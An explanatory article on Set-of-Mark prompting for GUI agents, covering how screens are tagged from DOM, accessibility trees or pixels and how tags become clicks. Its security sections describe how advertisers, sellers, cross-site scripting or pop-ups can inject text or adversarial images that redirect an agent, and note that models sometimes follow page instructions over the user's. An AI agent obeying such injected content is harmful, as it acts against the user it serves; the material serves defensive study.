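# Set-of-Mark Prompting for GUI Agents: How Numbered Tags Work and What They Change for Security

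## How an AI agent sees a screen and chooses where to click

A GUI agent is a program in which a language model operates a graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, buttons and text fields of a website, phone app or desktop program. The user states a task in ordinary words, and the agent carries it out by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. Most current agents use a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that accepts both images and text.

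Before each click, the model has to identify a target in a form that ordinary software can act on. In a coordinate agent, the model outputs a screen position, such as (412, 238). With Set-of-Mark prompting (SoM), the agent's software draws a numbered tag on each interface element in the screenshot, and the model answers with the number of its target. The choice of method affects how often clicks land on the intended element. It also affects security, because an attacker who wants to redirect a click needs different knowledge and access in each case.

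### One step of the loop

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, write one step of an agent's work as

aₜ ~ π(g, oₜ, mₜ)

Here g is the user's goal, oₜ is what the agent observes of the screen at step t, mₜ is what it has kept from earlier steps, and aₜ is the next action. The rule π turns these inputs into an action, and in practice this rule is the model. The sign ~ means the action comes from a probability distribution, so the same screen can produce different clicks on different runs.

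Five things happen in a step, and the model does only one of them.

1. The agent's software captures the screen, usually as a screenshot, sometimes with a structured description of the page.
2. The software builds the model's input from the task, the history and the new observation. Space is tight. By the figures in Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), each screenshot takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (the units in which models process input), so fewer than 100 screenshots can fill a 200,000-token window. Developers therefore drop or summarise old ones.
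3. The model answers, typically with some reasoning and a structured request such as a left click at a given position.
4. The software extracts the action from the answer and translates it into something the computer can perform. Checks can sit here too: in Google's *Computer use* documentation, the response may carry a safety decision that allows the action, blocks it or requires the user's confirmation.
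5. The software executes the action, captures the screen again and starts over, until the model stops requesting actions or the run reaches a step limit.

The model controls the screen only through other software. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide for its Claude models, the developer's own application receives each request, performs it and returns the result. With Set-of-Mark, the software also adds the tags when it builds the model's input and looks up the chosen tag when it extracts the action.

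Claude can return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a press of Enter, which the application runs in order without showing the model a new screenshot in between. OpenAI recommends that developers let GPT-6 Astra write short programs to operate the interface, but still supports individual mouse and keyboard actions.

### Three records of the same page

Suppose a user asks an agent to put the cheapest kettle in the basket. The browser window is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, and it shows a small shopping page with nine clickable elements. Positions are measured from the top left corner.

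| Tag | Element | Centre (x, y) | Who supplies the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop logo, a link to the home page | (60, 30) | Shop |
| 2 | Search box | (520, 30) | Shop |
| 3 | "Search" button | (820, 30) | Shop |
| 4 | Basket icon, without text | (1220, 30) | Shop |
| 5 | Advertising banner across the full width | (640, 90) | Advertiser |
| 6 | Photo of a steel kettle, £18 | (412, 170) | Seller A |
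| 7 | "Add to basket" button for the steel kettle | (412, 238) | Shop |
| 8 | Photo of a glass kettle, £25 | (868, 170) | Seller B |
| 9 | "Add to basket" button for the glass kettle | (868, 238) | Shop |

The right answer is button 7. An agent's software can find out about that button from three sources.

A screenshot is the most general way for an agent to see a screen, since every program that a person can use produces pixels. It preserves layout, pictures and anything that covers something else. But it has no structure. A button is a patch of colour with some letters on it, and nothing in the image marks where the button ends or whether it reacts to a click. Resolution is also limited. For Claude 4.6 models, for example, Anthropic's service shrinks any image with a long edge of more than 1,568 pixels.

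A web page also has a DOM (Document Object Model), the tree of elements from which the browser draws it. According to MDN's reference page *Accessibility tree*, the DOM holds an object for every element, attribute and piece of text in the page's code. It records button 7's exact label and place in the page, along with a great deal else. Bai and colleagues cite a web agent whose raw DOM input could reach 800,000 tokens, much of it decoration, repeated text and layout clutter. The DOM can also differ from what the browser displays, and a desktop spreadsheet or a phone game has no DOM.

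The accessibility tree is the most compact of the three. Browsers and operating systems keep it for assistive software such as screen readers, which read the screen aloud to people who cannot see it. According to MDN, an entry has a name, a description, a role and a state. For button 7, the role is "button" and the name is "Add to basket", which is close to what an agent needs. But the tree depends on how carefully developers build the page or app, and this leads to two kinds of gap.

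In one kind, the element is present but has no name. The basket icon, tag 4, would be a typical example because it shows no text that could supply one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, counted such gaps in AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of Android screens that developers use to train and test agents. Of the elements that needed a description, 57.27% had one, but among input controls such as text fields and switches, only 27.21% did. Tests built on the collection may slightly overstate how well agents perform, because among tappable graphics without text, those used in the recorded tasks had descriptions 9 percentage points more often than the others on the same screens. Websites have the same problem. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation, ran an automated check on the home pages of a million popular sites and found that 34.2%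 of form inputs lacked a proper label. Shopping sites had the most detected errors of any category, with 71.2 per page against an average of 51.

In the other kind, the element is missing from the tree. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, another developer guide, lists the usual cases: interfaces that a page draws on a single surface (a "canvas"), embedded video, remote desktops, and frames that load content from another site. Software can still number a nameless basket icon, because the tree records its role and position, but it can't number a button inside a canvas without analysing the pixels.

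The tree can also contain elements that are not visible on screen, as *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of agent efficiency, points out. *Tactile* (2026) warns that real applications often expose trees that are noisy, out of date or misleading. The *Tactile* system therefore reads the tree where it can, falls back on text recognised in the screenshot, and uses purely visual control as a last resort. Many agents combine these sources in a similar way.

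### Picking the right button and missing it

Grounding means linking a description, such as "the button that adds the cheaper kettle", to the right place or element on the screen. It is a separate skill from deciding what to do. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how GUI agents fail, counts a failure as a grounding error only when the model's reasoning identifies the correct visible target but the action misses it or fails to activate it.

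A model can identify the right element and still click in the wrong place. In one case from *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a model had to click "Notifications" in a sidebar. It correctly described the entry as just below "Privacy and data" and above "Security and logins", but then gave coordinates that pointed somewhere else. A model can recognise an entry and read its neighbours without measuring anything, but to click by position it has to convert the entry's location in the image into two numbers and write them as text.

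Small targets are harder to click accurately, and shrinking the screenshot makes them smaller. Anthropic calculates that a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3,840 × 2,160 display is about 5 pixels wide when the image is shrunk to 1,280 × 720. If the service shrinks the screenshot and the agent's software doesn't adjust for it, a click can miss even when the model locates the target correctly, because the software applies coordinates from the smaller image to the full-size screen. In guidance for its spring 2026 models, Anthropic calls this mismatch the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions.

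How much harm these errors do depends on the software. For *MatToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on materials-science programs, researchers inspected runs of the model Doubao-seed-1-8 by hand. About 30% of the runs that used the graphical interface contained at least one grounding error, and the agent recovered in half of those. One failed run shows how one bad click leads to others. The agent kept clicking lookalike toolbar icons, and by step 40 the program had 19 data grids open. The 30% figure comes from one model on specialist software with crowded toolbars, so it is not a general rate.

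In October 2024, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could now return coordinates on a screenshot, which earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not do reliably. Set-of-Mark dates from 2023, before this improvement, when agents had a stronger reason to avoid coordinates.

### "Click (412, 238)" and "click [7]"

On the shopping page, a coordinate agent's model outputs "click (412, 238)", and the software moves the pointer there and clicks. The software doesn't need any information about buttons, so the method works on a canvas or a remote desktop as well as on a web page. It also tolerates small errors. If button 7 is 104 pixels wide and 28 high, a click can land 50 pixels to the side of its center and still hit it, but only about 14 pixels above or below.

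If the model receives a resized screenshot, the software must convert the model's coordinates to match the real display. Suppose the display measures 2,560 × 1,440 and the model received a 1,280 × 720 version. If the model chooses (412, 238), the software must double both numbers and click at (824, 476). Without this conversion, it clicks at (412, 238) on the display, which corresponds to (206, 119) in the model's image. On this page, that point lies on the lower edge of the advertising banner if the banner is 60 pixels high.

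When an agent uses numbered tags, its model answers with a tag, such as "click [7]", and the software clicks the element it gave that number. The model doesn't have to estimate coordinates, so the scale of the image doesn't matter. But a wrong number is never a near miss, because it selects a different element. If a shop page lists two kettles and the model answers 9 instead of 7, the software clicks the button for the wrong one. The button names do little to prevent this mistake, since both are "Add to basket" and only the layout shows which price belongs to which button.

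The two methods also give different results when the page moves. Suppose the banner grows by 60 pixels after the screenshot and pushes the kettles down. The point (412, 238) now falls on the photo of the steel kettle, but a stored link from tag 7 to its button still works. Anthropic's browser tool uses text references of this kind, without drawing them on the image, and the company advises developers to prefer them wherever a page has a usable accessibility tree. These references expire when the page changes substantially. Anthropic also tells developers not to renumber references that the model still holds, because an old number would then point to a different element without warning.

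People also use numbered elements to control computers by voice. In Windows 11, saying "Show numbers" labels the items on the screen, and saying "Click three" then selects the item numbered 3. Microsoft's *Use voice to interact with items on the screen* describes a case much like the two kettle buttons, in which a settings page has two buttons called "Add device", so the software numbers both and asks which one the user means. For items that get no number, Microsoft refers users to a grid for steering the pointer, which in effect means using coordinates again. Voice-control programs also differ in which items they label. According to the comparison table *Differences between voice control software*, Apple's iOS version labels everything, while its macOS version labels only interactive items.

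### Who can put content on the screen

Of the nine elements on the shopping page, the shop supplies six. The rest come from outsiders, and the agent reads them all.

A site owner has the most control, including over the code, the names in the accessibility tree, the layout and when each part appears. An attacker can gain some of that control on an honest site by exploiting a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets outsiders run their own scripts in its pages. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) mentions this route and a simpler one, buying an advertising slot. An advertiser on the example page would control the banner's picture and perhaps the text that describes it, but none of the buttons. Seller B controls the photo of the glass kettle and, on most marketplaces, its title. The photo reaches the model through the screenshot, and the title can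 also reach it as text.

An attacker can also send the agent a message, without placing anything on the shop's page. Zhang and colleagues note that a clickable image in an email or chat appears on the screen as soon as the agent opens the message. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) add linked files, such as PDFs and spreadsheets, and error messages from other programs. They assume a remote attacker who can shape all this material but cannot break into the agent's platform or alter the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

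### Terms for attacks

Prompt injection means placing text or images in content that an agent will read so that the agent follows the attacker instead of the user. It can work because the user's task and the page's contents arrive in the same model input. Anthropic trains its models to resist prompt injection and scans what the tools return, but warns in its documentation that Claude sometimes follows instructions on a page even when they conflict with the user's. Jones and colleagues point out that the instructions can come in "through the pixels", as part of a rendered image rather than as text in the page's code, so a filter that inspects only text will not find them.

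An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to alter a model's output. It need not contain readable words, and a person may see only an ordinary photo of a kettle. Attackers usually compute one by repeatedly working out how the model's output responds to each pixel and adjusting the pixels accordingly. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues considered this a practical drawback because such attacks took thousands of steps to optimise and carried over less well to commercial models whose weights are secret.

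An attacker has the model's weights and code in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack. These terms don't cover other knowledge that could help the attacker. In their default setting, Zhang and colleagues attacked commercial models without access to the weights, but assumed the attacker knew the user's request, the position of the pop-up and the kind of agent in use.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an attempt. Zhang and colleagues count each step in which a malicious pop-up is on the screen as an attempt, and each step in which the agent clicks it as a success. If the pop-up appears in eight steps of a run and the agent clicks it in six, the rate is 75%. A study that counts whole runs, and treats a single click as a success for the attacker, would score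 the same run as 100%.

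## How Set-of-Mark prompting labels an image

Set-of-Mark prompting, the method behind an answer like "click [7]", was first used on photographs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*. GPT-4V, the vision-language model that OpenAI had just released, could describe a picture fluently but was poor at giving accurate coordinates for an object in it, such as a dog. Earlier researchers had drawn a red circle or a few arrows on an image to show a model where to look, which works for one object or a handful. Yang and colleagues marked every region at once and gave each mark a name that the model could use in its answer.

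### From a picture to a marked picture

A vision-language model F takes an image I and a text T and returns an answer:

answer = F(I, T)

Set-of-Mark prompting changes one of the two inputs:

answer = F(SoM(I), T)

Here I is the original image, a grid of H × W pixels with three colour values each, and SoM(I) is a copy with the marks drawn on it. T is the user's text and F is the model. The method changes neither, so it needs no training. The text doesn't have to mention the marks. Given a marked photo of a room and an ordinary question, GPT-4V referred to one laptop as 9 and to the lamp as 12. A user can also refer to marks in the question, such as by asking whether the fruit in 3 can go into the bowl marked 2.

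Set-of-Mark prompting starts with a segmentation model, which divides the image into K regions and outputs a mask for each. A mask is a grid the same size as the image, with a 1 for every pixel in the region and a 0 for every other pixel. Yang and colleagues used four such models: MaskDINO for precision, SEEM for objects outside a fixed list of categories, and SAM and Semantic-SAM for parts of objects as well as whole ones. The user chooses how finely to divide the image and can select regions by hand. If the segmentation model misses an object, the vision-language model has no number to refer to it by.

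The software keeps a list of which mark belongs to which mask. If the model answers that the laptop behind the beer bottle is number 6, the software looks up mask 6 to get the laptop's pixel-level outline, which GPT-4V could not draw itself.

### Marks a model can read and write

Yang and colleagues required a mark to be "interpretable", meaning the model can recognise it in the picture, and "speakable", meaning the model can write it in its answer. A red circle is interpretable but not speakable, because in a picture with twelve red circles the model has no short way to write which one it means. A number meets both requirements, because the model can read it like any other printed text and repeat it in its output. It also takes up little of the image. Boxes and outlines can show how far a region extends, but they still need a number or letter to identify them.

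Numeric marks work poorly on an image that already contains many numbers. On a sheet of arithmetic problems, a 7 could be a mark or part of a sum, and Yang and colleagues warn that numeric marks will confuse GPT-4V there. They advise against using letters on a screenshot of a document for the same reason. They left automatic selection of the mark type to later work. A shopping page is difficult to label with either type because it contains words as well as prices, ratings and quantities, and a seller who supplies a product photo can put any number in it.

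### Where each mark goes

A mark placed at the centre of a large region often lands on top of a smaller region, so Yang and colleagues wrote a short placement algorithm to avoid this.

Suppose a photograph 100 pixels wide and 96 high shows a table from above, filling the whole picture. A square envelope lies in the upper right, with a small stamp near the envelope's corner. The mask for the table includes everything lying on it, and the mask for the envelope includes the stamp.

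| Region | Extent | Area (pixels) | Centre | Where the mark goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp | x 92–98, y 2–8 | 36 | (95, 5) | Just beside the stamp |
| Envelope | x 36–100, y 0–64 | 4,096 | (68, 32) | (68, 32) |
| Table | x 0–100, y 0–96 | 9,600 | (50, 48) | (20, 76) |

With marks at the centres, the table's number would land on the envelope, and a model could easily take it for the envelope's number.

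The algorithm sorts the regions by area and starts with the smallest, the stamp. It finds the point farthest from the stamp's edges, (95, 5), which is only 3 pixels from each side. A readable digit there would hide the stamp, so the algorithm moves the mark slightly off it. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4V could still match such marks to their regions.

The algorithm processes the envelope next. It removes the stamp's pixels, then searches the remaining area for the point farthest from any edge. That point is the envelope's centre, which is 32 pixels from each side and slightly farther from the stamp.

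The algorithm removes both smaller regions from the table. This leaves an L shape, with a strip 36 pixels wide down the left side and a strip 32 pixels high along the bottom. The roomiest spot is where the strips meet, at (20, 76), which is 20 pixels from the left edge, the bottom edge and the nearest corner of the envelope. Elsewhere in the left strip, no point is more than 18 pixels from the nearest edge.

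In symbols, for the k-th region in the sorted list, the mark goes to

cₖ = the point p in rₖ \ (r₁ ∪ … ∪ rₖ₋₁) with the largest d(p)

where rₖ is the region, the expression after the backslash is everything the algorithm has already handled, and d(p) is the distance from p to the nearest boundary of the remaining area. A standard image operation, the distance transform, computes d for every pixel. The order of the list matters. If the table came first, it would claim the whole picture and leave no pixels for the envelope or the stamp.

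The algorithm prevents overlaps, but the model can still connect a number with the wrong object. In one photo, the mark for a backpack was on the upper part of its wearer's body. When Yang and colleagues asked which mark was the person, GPT-4V gave the backpack's number. They reported such cases as observations and did not measure how accuracy changes with mark placement.

Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, measured the effect of marker style on simpler tasks. They asked models which of two marked points in a photo was closer to the camera, or which marked point in a second photo matched one in the first. They gave nine models the same questions with 16 alternative marker styles, and the style alone changed accuracy by up to 21%. On the depth question, the size of the marker and the position of its label generally mattered more than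 its colour or shape, but no style was best for every model. Llama 4 Scout beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers and lost to it with blue ones. An agent's developer therefore can't assume that a tag design chosen for one model will suit the next.

### The scores from 2023

GPT-4V had no API when Yang and colleagues tested it, so they pasted each marked image into a new ChatGPT chat by hand and could test only small samples.

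| Task and dataset | Sample | GPT-4V with marks | A specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name each marked region (COCO) | 100 images, 567 regions | 75.7 | MaskDINO, 80.7 |
| Name each marked region (ADE20K) | 100 images, 488 regions | 63.4 | OpenSeeD, 23.4 |
| Match phrases to regions (Flickr30K) | 100 images, 274 phrases | 89.2 | Grounding DINO, 90.5 |
| Box the object described (RefCOCOg) | 100 images, 177 objects | 86.4 | Grounding DINO, 86.1 |
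| Outline the object described (RefCOCOg) | 100 images, 177 objects | 75.6 | PolyFormer, 67.2 |
| Follow objects through a video (DAVIS) | 71 images, 157 objects | 78.8 | SegGPT, 75.6 |

The scores use different measures, so they are comparable only within a row.

The paper's main claim, that GPT-4V with marks outperformed models fine-tuned for the task, comes from tests on RefCOCOg, which pairs photos with descriptions of single objects. The evidence for boxes is weak. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. GPT-4V scored 0.3 points more than Grounding DINO, a difference of less than one of the 177 objects, and Grounding DINO's score comes from the full validation set instead of the sample. The evidence for outlines is stronger because PolyFormer ran on the same 100 images, and its average overlap with the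 true outlines was 67.2, compared with 75.6 for GPT-4V.

The gap between GPT-4V's own scores with and without marks is much larger. It scored 25.7 when the researchers asked it to write box coordinates and 86.4 when it used marks. With marks, GPT-4V only had to pick a number. MaskDINO had already found and outlined the objects, and the software turned the chosen outline into a box, so the gain belongs to the whole system.

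The results also depended on segmentation quality. When Yang and colleagues replaced MaskDINO's outlines with the correct ones, the outline score rose from 75.6 to 90.1, so faulty or missing regions had lowered the score by 14.5 points. They traced most of the remaining failures to ambiguous or wrong annotations in the dataset. In another comparison, on Flickr30K, adding a box around each region to its number and mask raised the score from 84.4 to 89.2, or about 13 more correct phrases out of 274.

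All these numbers come from one model in the autumn of 2023, so they are weak evidence of what models can do today, with or without marks.

### Teaching other models to read marks

Yang and colleagues also tried LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, two open models of the time, but neither could interpret the marks well. The researchers guessed that GPT-4V could because of its much larger scale and because its training data may have included figures and charts with labelled parts. They had no inside knowledge of how OpenAI trained it.

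*List Items One by One* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) identifies three abilities needed to read a marked image: reading the tags, recognising the objects, and connecting each tag with its object. LLaVA-1.5 seemed to lack only the third. Its attention maps, which show the parts of an image that weigh most in the model's processing, covered both the numbers and the objects. But when the researchers asked it to list the seven tagged objects in a photo of a vase, it listed more than seven and repeated itself. For a photo of a bird, it ignored the tags and wrote a caption.

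It had little chance to learn the third ability from its training data. Yan and colleagues used a classifier to pick the 2,000 images most likely to be tagged from each of two collections used to train LLaVA models, then checked them by eye. They found 12 tagged images in the collection of 595,000 and 86 in the collection of 558,000. This fits the guess about training data, though it can't show what GPT-4V was trained on.

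Their remedy was to have the model practice describing every tagged item in numerical order. They used Semantic-SAM to divide ordinary photos into regions, added tags, and had GPT-4V write the descriptions. GPT-4V sometimes attached a number to a distant object that was easier to describe, so the researchers adjusted its instructions and supplied correct examples written by people.

A separate test of how well models list tags used examples built from a dataset with known objects. After training on 10,000 of these examples, LLaVA-1.5 listed tagged objects more accurately than GPT-4V did without such training. LLaVA had an advantage because it had practised on the dataset's own category names, but the result still shows that the skill takes little practice. Increasing the number of examples from 50,000 to 100,000 brought only a slight improvement.

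Training on tagged images also improved results on untagged ones, and most of the benefit did not depend on having tags in the test images. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about images, the larger LLaVA model's score rose from 70.7 to 75.3 on plain images and to 73.3 on tagged ones. On a test of whether the model invents objects, its score rose from 85.9 to 86.6 without tags and to 87.0 with them.

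In *Magma*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on marked images from the start, including about 2.7 million interface screenshots. On screenshots, they put each number at the corner of its element's box farthest from the boxes already drawn. For videos and robot recordings, the model also learned to predict the path of marked points through later frames, a technique they call Trace-of-Mark.

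They then trained the same model on the same data without either kind of mark. On a web test in which a model picks the element to act on, it scored 25.2 without marks and 71.8 with them. A version trained on interface data without robot data, videos or marks scored 58.3, so most of the gain from marks recovered performance lost by mixing in the other data. On ScreenSpot, which tests whether a model can find interface elements, marks raised the score from 57.4 to 61.4.

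Some researchers have since stopped drawing marks on the image. In *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model selects where marks belong, and a small added network writes them into the model's internal representation of the image. One reason for this change is that drawing marks depends on outside tools. In the paper's example, a detector finds only 9 of 36 objects, so a model that relies on its marks miscounts the objects.

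### What marks do for newer models

Newer models might no longer need drawn marks. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 500 puzzles from the SPaRC collection. In each puzzle, the model must find a path through a grid from start to exit while obeying rules shown as symbols. The researchers kept the puzzles the same and added marks in steps: the letters S and E at the two ends, row and column numbers along the border, coordinates printed in every cell, and finally words in place of the symbols. The printed coordinates resemble Set-of-Mark tags because they give every cell a name the model can read and write.

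Marks still helped a great deal. The strongest model, Qwen 3.5 397B, solved 14.4% of the plain puzzles and 48.4% of the fully marked ones. Marking only the two ends raised its score to 32.6%, and coordinates in the cells raised it to 47.8%. On plain boards, this model recognised the start only 69% of the time and the exit 48% of the time. The two weakest models, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2, stayed below 1% with every kind of mark, because they couldn't plan a path even when they knew where things were.

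With the marks, the share of paths with the right start and end rose from 11.8% to around 90%, averaged over all seven models. The share that avoided forbidden cells showed no clear trend, so the marks corrected errors of location but had little effect on errors of reasoning.

Badly made marks hurt performance. Qwen 3.5 397B fell to 4.4% when Kaesberg and colleagues added grid lines but left the margin for row and column numbers blank, and reached 16.8% when the numbers were printed there. With the blank margin, the models named cells one step away from the right ones much more often, apparently because they counted the margin as part of the board. Some marks also made symbols harder to recognise, and rotating a board together with its coordinates cut Qwen's recognition of whole boards by 33.4 points.

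The researchers designed these marks for this one type of puzzle and limit their claims to it. Part of the improvement comes from the letters at the start and exit, which supply information the task requires. The researchers did not test any closed models.

*Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to Set-of-Mark. The researchers asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini, to count the shapes of one kind in 200 scenes of outlined shapes, with and without a number on every shape. Numbering the shapes improved accuracy for all five models, by about 17 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-VL and by 6 for Claude and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Shading the shapes or adding grid lines helped little on this task and sometimes reduced accuracy.

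Gemini probably gained less because it already numbered the shapes itself in 52% of its answers on plain images. On the same images, GPT-5.4 mini mostly relied on vague phrases such as "on the left side" and sometimes counted a shape twice. When the images included numbers, Gemini referred to them in every answer and GPT-5.4 mini in 86%.

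## How an agent tags an interface and turns a tag back into a click

In the counting test with numbered shapes, the researchers drew the shapes themselves, so they knew where every number belonged. An agent's software starts with an unfamiliar screen, so before each click it has to find the elements, number them, describe them to the model and record what each number stands for. Developers take the elements' positions from the DOM, the accessibility tree or the screenshot's pixels, and each source has its own gaps and mistakes.

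### Tags from the DOM

A browser already holds the position and size of everything on a page, so the software can query the browser for them. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site. Its software runs a JavaScript script that finds every element a user can interact with, draws a box around it and adds a number in the same colour.

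One example is a shop page with a fax machine. The photo is tagged 31, the product name 32 and the "Add to Cart" button 33. The model also receives the price, $279.49, as text, but the price has no number because clicking it does nothing.

The element order comes from the page's code. According to *The Impact of Element Ordering on LM Agent Performance* (2024), which tests the same agent, the software goes through the DOM in "pre-order", listing each element before the elements inside it. Two buttons side by side on the screen can therefore have numbers far apart.

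*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent for live websites that uses a ready-made script of this kind. The script selects elements by their type in the page's code, such as links, buttons and text boxes, without image recognition. A photo of a button gets a tag only if the code makes the photo clickable. The script can also miss elements, such as a button that a programmer built from a plain block of the page instead of the proper type. WebVoyager draws all boxes and labels in black because the agent succeeded more often that way than with several colours.

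A script also can't tag buttons inside a canvas. *CUA-Suite* (2026), a collection of recorded demonstrations for training desktop agents, notes that datasets built from DOM trees have the same gap.

### Tags from the accessibility tree

Most desktop programs have no DOM, so *OSWorld* (2024), a test of agents on a complete Ubuntu desktop, relies on the accessibility tree. This tree is compact for a single web page, but *OSWorld*'s raw trees cover a whole desktop and contain millions of tokens.

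The software therefore filters the tree by checking each element's type, whether it is visible and available, and whether it contains text or an image. In the tagged setting, it then draws a numbered box around every remaining element, using positions from the tree. *Spider2-V* (2024), which follows the same method in a test on data-science software, explains that one attribute gives an element's position and another its size, which together define a rectangle. The filter can remove a button that the task needs if it is too strict, or leave tags on invisible elements if it is too lax.

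Some programs give the software few elements to filter. *AUTO-Explorer* (2025), which describes a system for collecting training data, found that Adobe Premiere Pro does not readily expose its elements through UI Automation, the Windows counterpart of Ubuntu's accessibility service. For such programs, the system recognises the text on the screen and finds icons by comparing the screenshot with stored pictures of them. People have to label those pictures by hand, so the method doesn't extend easily to new software.

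Phones have a similar record, an XML file that describes the screen. The survey of mobile agents in *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists AppAgent as combining this file with a numbered screenshot. Other agents in the survey make their tags from the image alone.

Researchers still build tags from accessibility trees. *ScienceBoard* (2025), a test on scientific software, does so on Ubuntu. But *OS-Omni* (November 2026), another test, gives agents only the screenshot in its main setting and keeps the tree for debugging and for experiments that compare input types.

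### Tags from the pixels

A screen parser needs only the screenshot. The best-known example is OmniParser, which Lu, Yang and colleagues built so that tags would also work outside the browser (*OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent*, 2024). It combines a model that detects clickable regions, a text recogniser and a model that describes icons.

For the detector, Lu and colleagues trained YOLOv8, a fast object-detection model, on about 67,000 screenshots of web pages. They took the correct boxes from the DOM, so nobody had to draw them. The detector also worked well on phone screens, although this training used only web pages. But if the DOM has no entry for a button inside a canvas, the training data has no box for it either, and the detector may learn to treat such buttons as background.

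The text recogniser finds and reads the words on the screen. It draws its boxes around lines of text, so they may not match the areas that respond to a click.

Both components often find the same item, so the software merges their results and removes boxes that overlap by more than 90%. Lu and colleagues give this threshold but not the formula for overlap, which can determine whether an item gets one tag or two. Suppose the words on the example shopping page's "Add to basket" button, which is 104 pixels wide and 28 high, fill an area of 88 by 14 pixels. If overlap means the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover, it is 42%, so the software keeps both boxes and the button gets two tags. If overlap means the share of the smaller box that lies inside the larger one, it is 100%, and the software removes one box. The software then places a number next to each remaining box,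 using a simple procedure that keeps the numbers off other boxes as far as possible.

The last component writes a short description of each icon. Lu and colleagues started with BLIP-2, a general image-captioning model, which described the icons' shapes and colours. It captioned one icon "a grey and white image of a gear wheel". After they trained it further on 7,185 icon images with descriptions from GPT-4o, it captioned the same icon "Settings".

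Developers can also combine sources. *Windows Agent Arena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on a Windows 11 desktop and introduces one called Navi. Navi can take its elements from UI Automation, the DOM, OmniParser, or a general object detector (Grounding DINO) paired with a text recogniser (Tesseract). It did best when it combined the UI Automation tree with pixel-based detection. The detector can find custom-drawn buttons that are missing from the tree, and the tree can supply exact names for elements that the detector finds only as shapes. However, each added source may box a button that another source has already boxed.

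### What the model receives

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) give an example of a parser's output in *MIP against Agent*. They ran the Windows Agent Arena agent with OmniParser to attack it with altered images, and the example comes from a page on the social network Bluesky, open in Microsoft Edge. The output consists of the screenshot with numbered boxes and the candidate list, a text that gives each tag's element type and description and, in this example, its location. Six entries from the list follow, with locations converted to percentages of the screen's width and height.

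| Tag | Description | Type | Distance from left edge | Distance from top edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | InPrivate | text | 2–5% | 1–2% |
| 1 | Discover | text | 11–14% | 1–2% |
| 2 | Bluesky | text | 15–18% | 1–2% |
| 59 | Calendar | icon | 71–74% | 95–100% |
| 60 | a search function | icon | 29–30% | 96–99% |
| 61 | Redo | icon | 3–6% | 3–6% |

The parser writes each location as four fractions, for the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box. Tag 59 begins 71% of the way across the screen and touches the bottom of the screen, where Windows has its taskbar. Tag 61 is in the top left corner, so the tags aren't numbered from top to bottom. Its description, "Redo", may be wrong, because Edge's reload button is in about that place and has a circular arrow that looks much like a redo symbol.

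The parser found 62 elements on this page and 18 on a plain desktop. The model's whole text input was about 5,200 tokens for the page and 4,000 for the desktop, a difference that Aichberger and colleagues attribute to the number of elements. Each additional element therefore added roughly 27 tokens. At this rate, the 18 desktop elements account for only about 500 of the 4,000 tokens. Most of the rest must be text that the agent sends regardless of what is on the screen, chiefly its standing instructions.

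Those instructions show that the picture and the list can differ. They tell the model to expect plain screenshots from the previous and current steps, and a tagged version of the current one. The tagged version has boxes around images and icons only. Text elements have numbers in the list but not in the picture, so the model has to find "Discover" by reading the screen or using its location. The instructions warn that these unmarked elements may be the most relevant.

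Agents that work with the DOM send a similar list. In *VisualWebArena*, each line has a number, an element type and some text, but no location, and a captioning model describes the images. Koh and colleagues cut this text off after 3,840 tokens, so on a long page a button can have a number in the picture but no entry in the list. *WebVoyager* adds labels that page authors write for screen readers, which never appear on the screen. Part of the list therefore comes directly from the page's author, while OmniParser uses only what it can read or infer from the pixels.

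The model picks the right tag much more often when it is also given the descriptions. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4V 112 simple instructions, such as "click on settings", each with a tagged screenshot. The model chose the right tag 70.5% of the time from the screenshot alone and 93.8% of the time with the descriptions. On screens with more than 40 boxes, the rate rose from 62% to 90%. Every instruction referred to an element that OmniParser had already found, so the test doesn't measure how often the parser misses elements.

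### From a number back to an element

The model answers in free text. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends "Click [21]" and adds that this element matches the product. The agent's software extracts the command, for instance by searching for a fixed text pattern, and discards the explanation. If the model argues for a steel kettle but writes the number of a glass one, the software clicks the glass one.

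The software then turns the number into an element or position to click, a step called tag resolution. The result depends on what the software stored when it made the tag.

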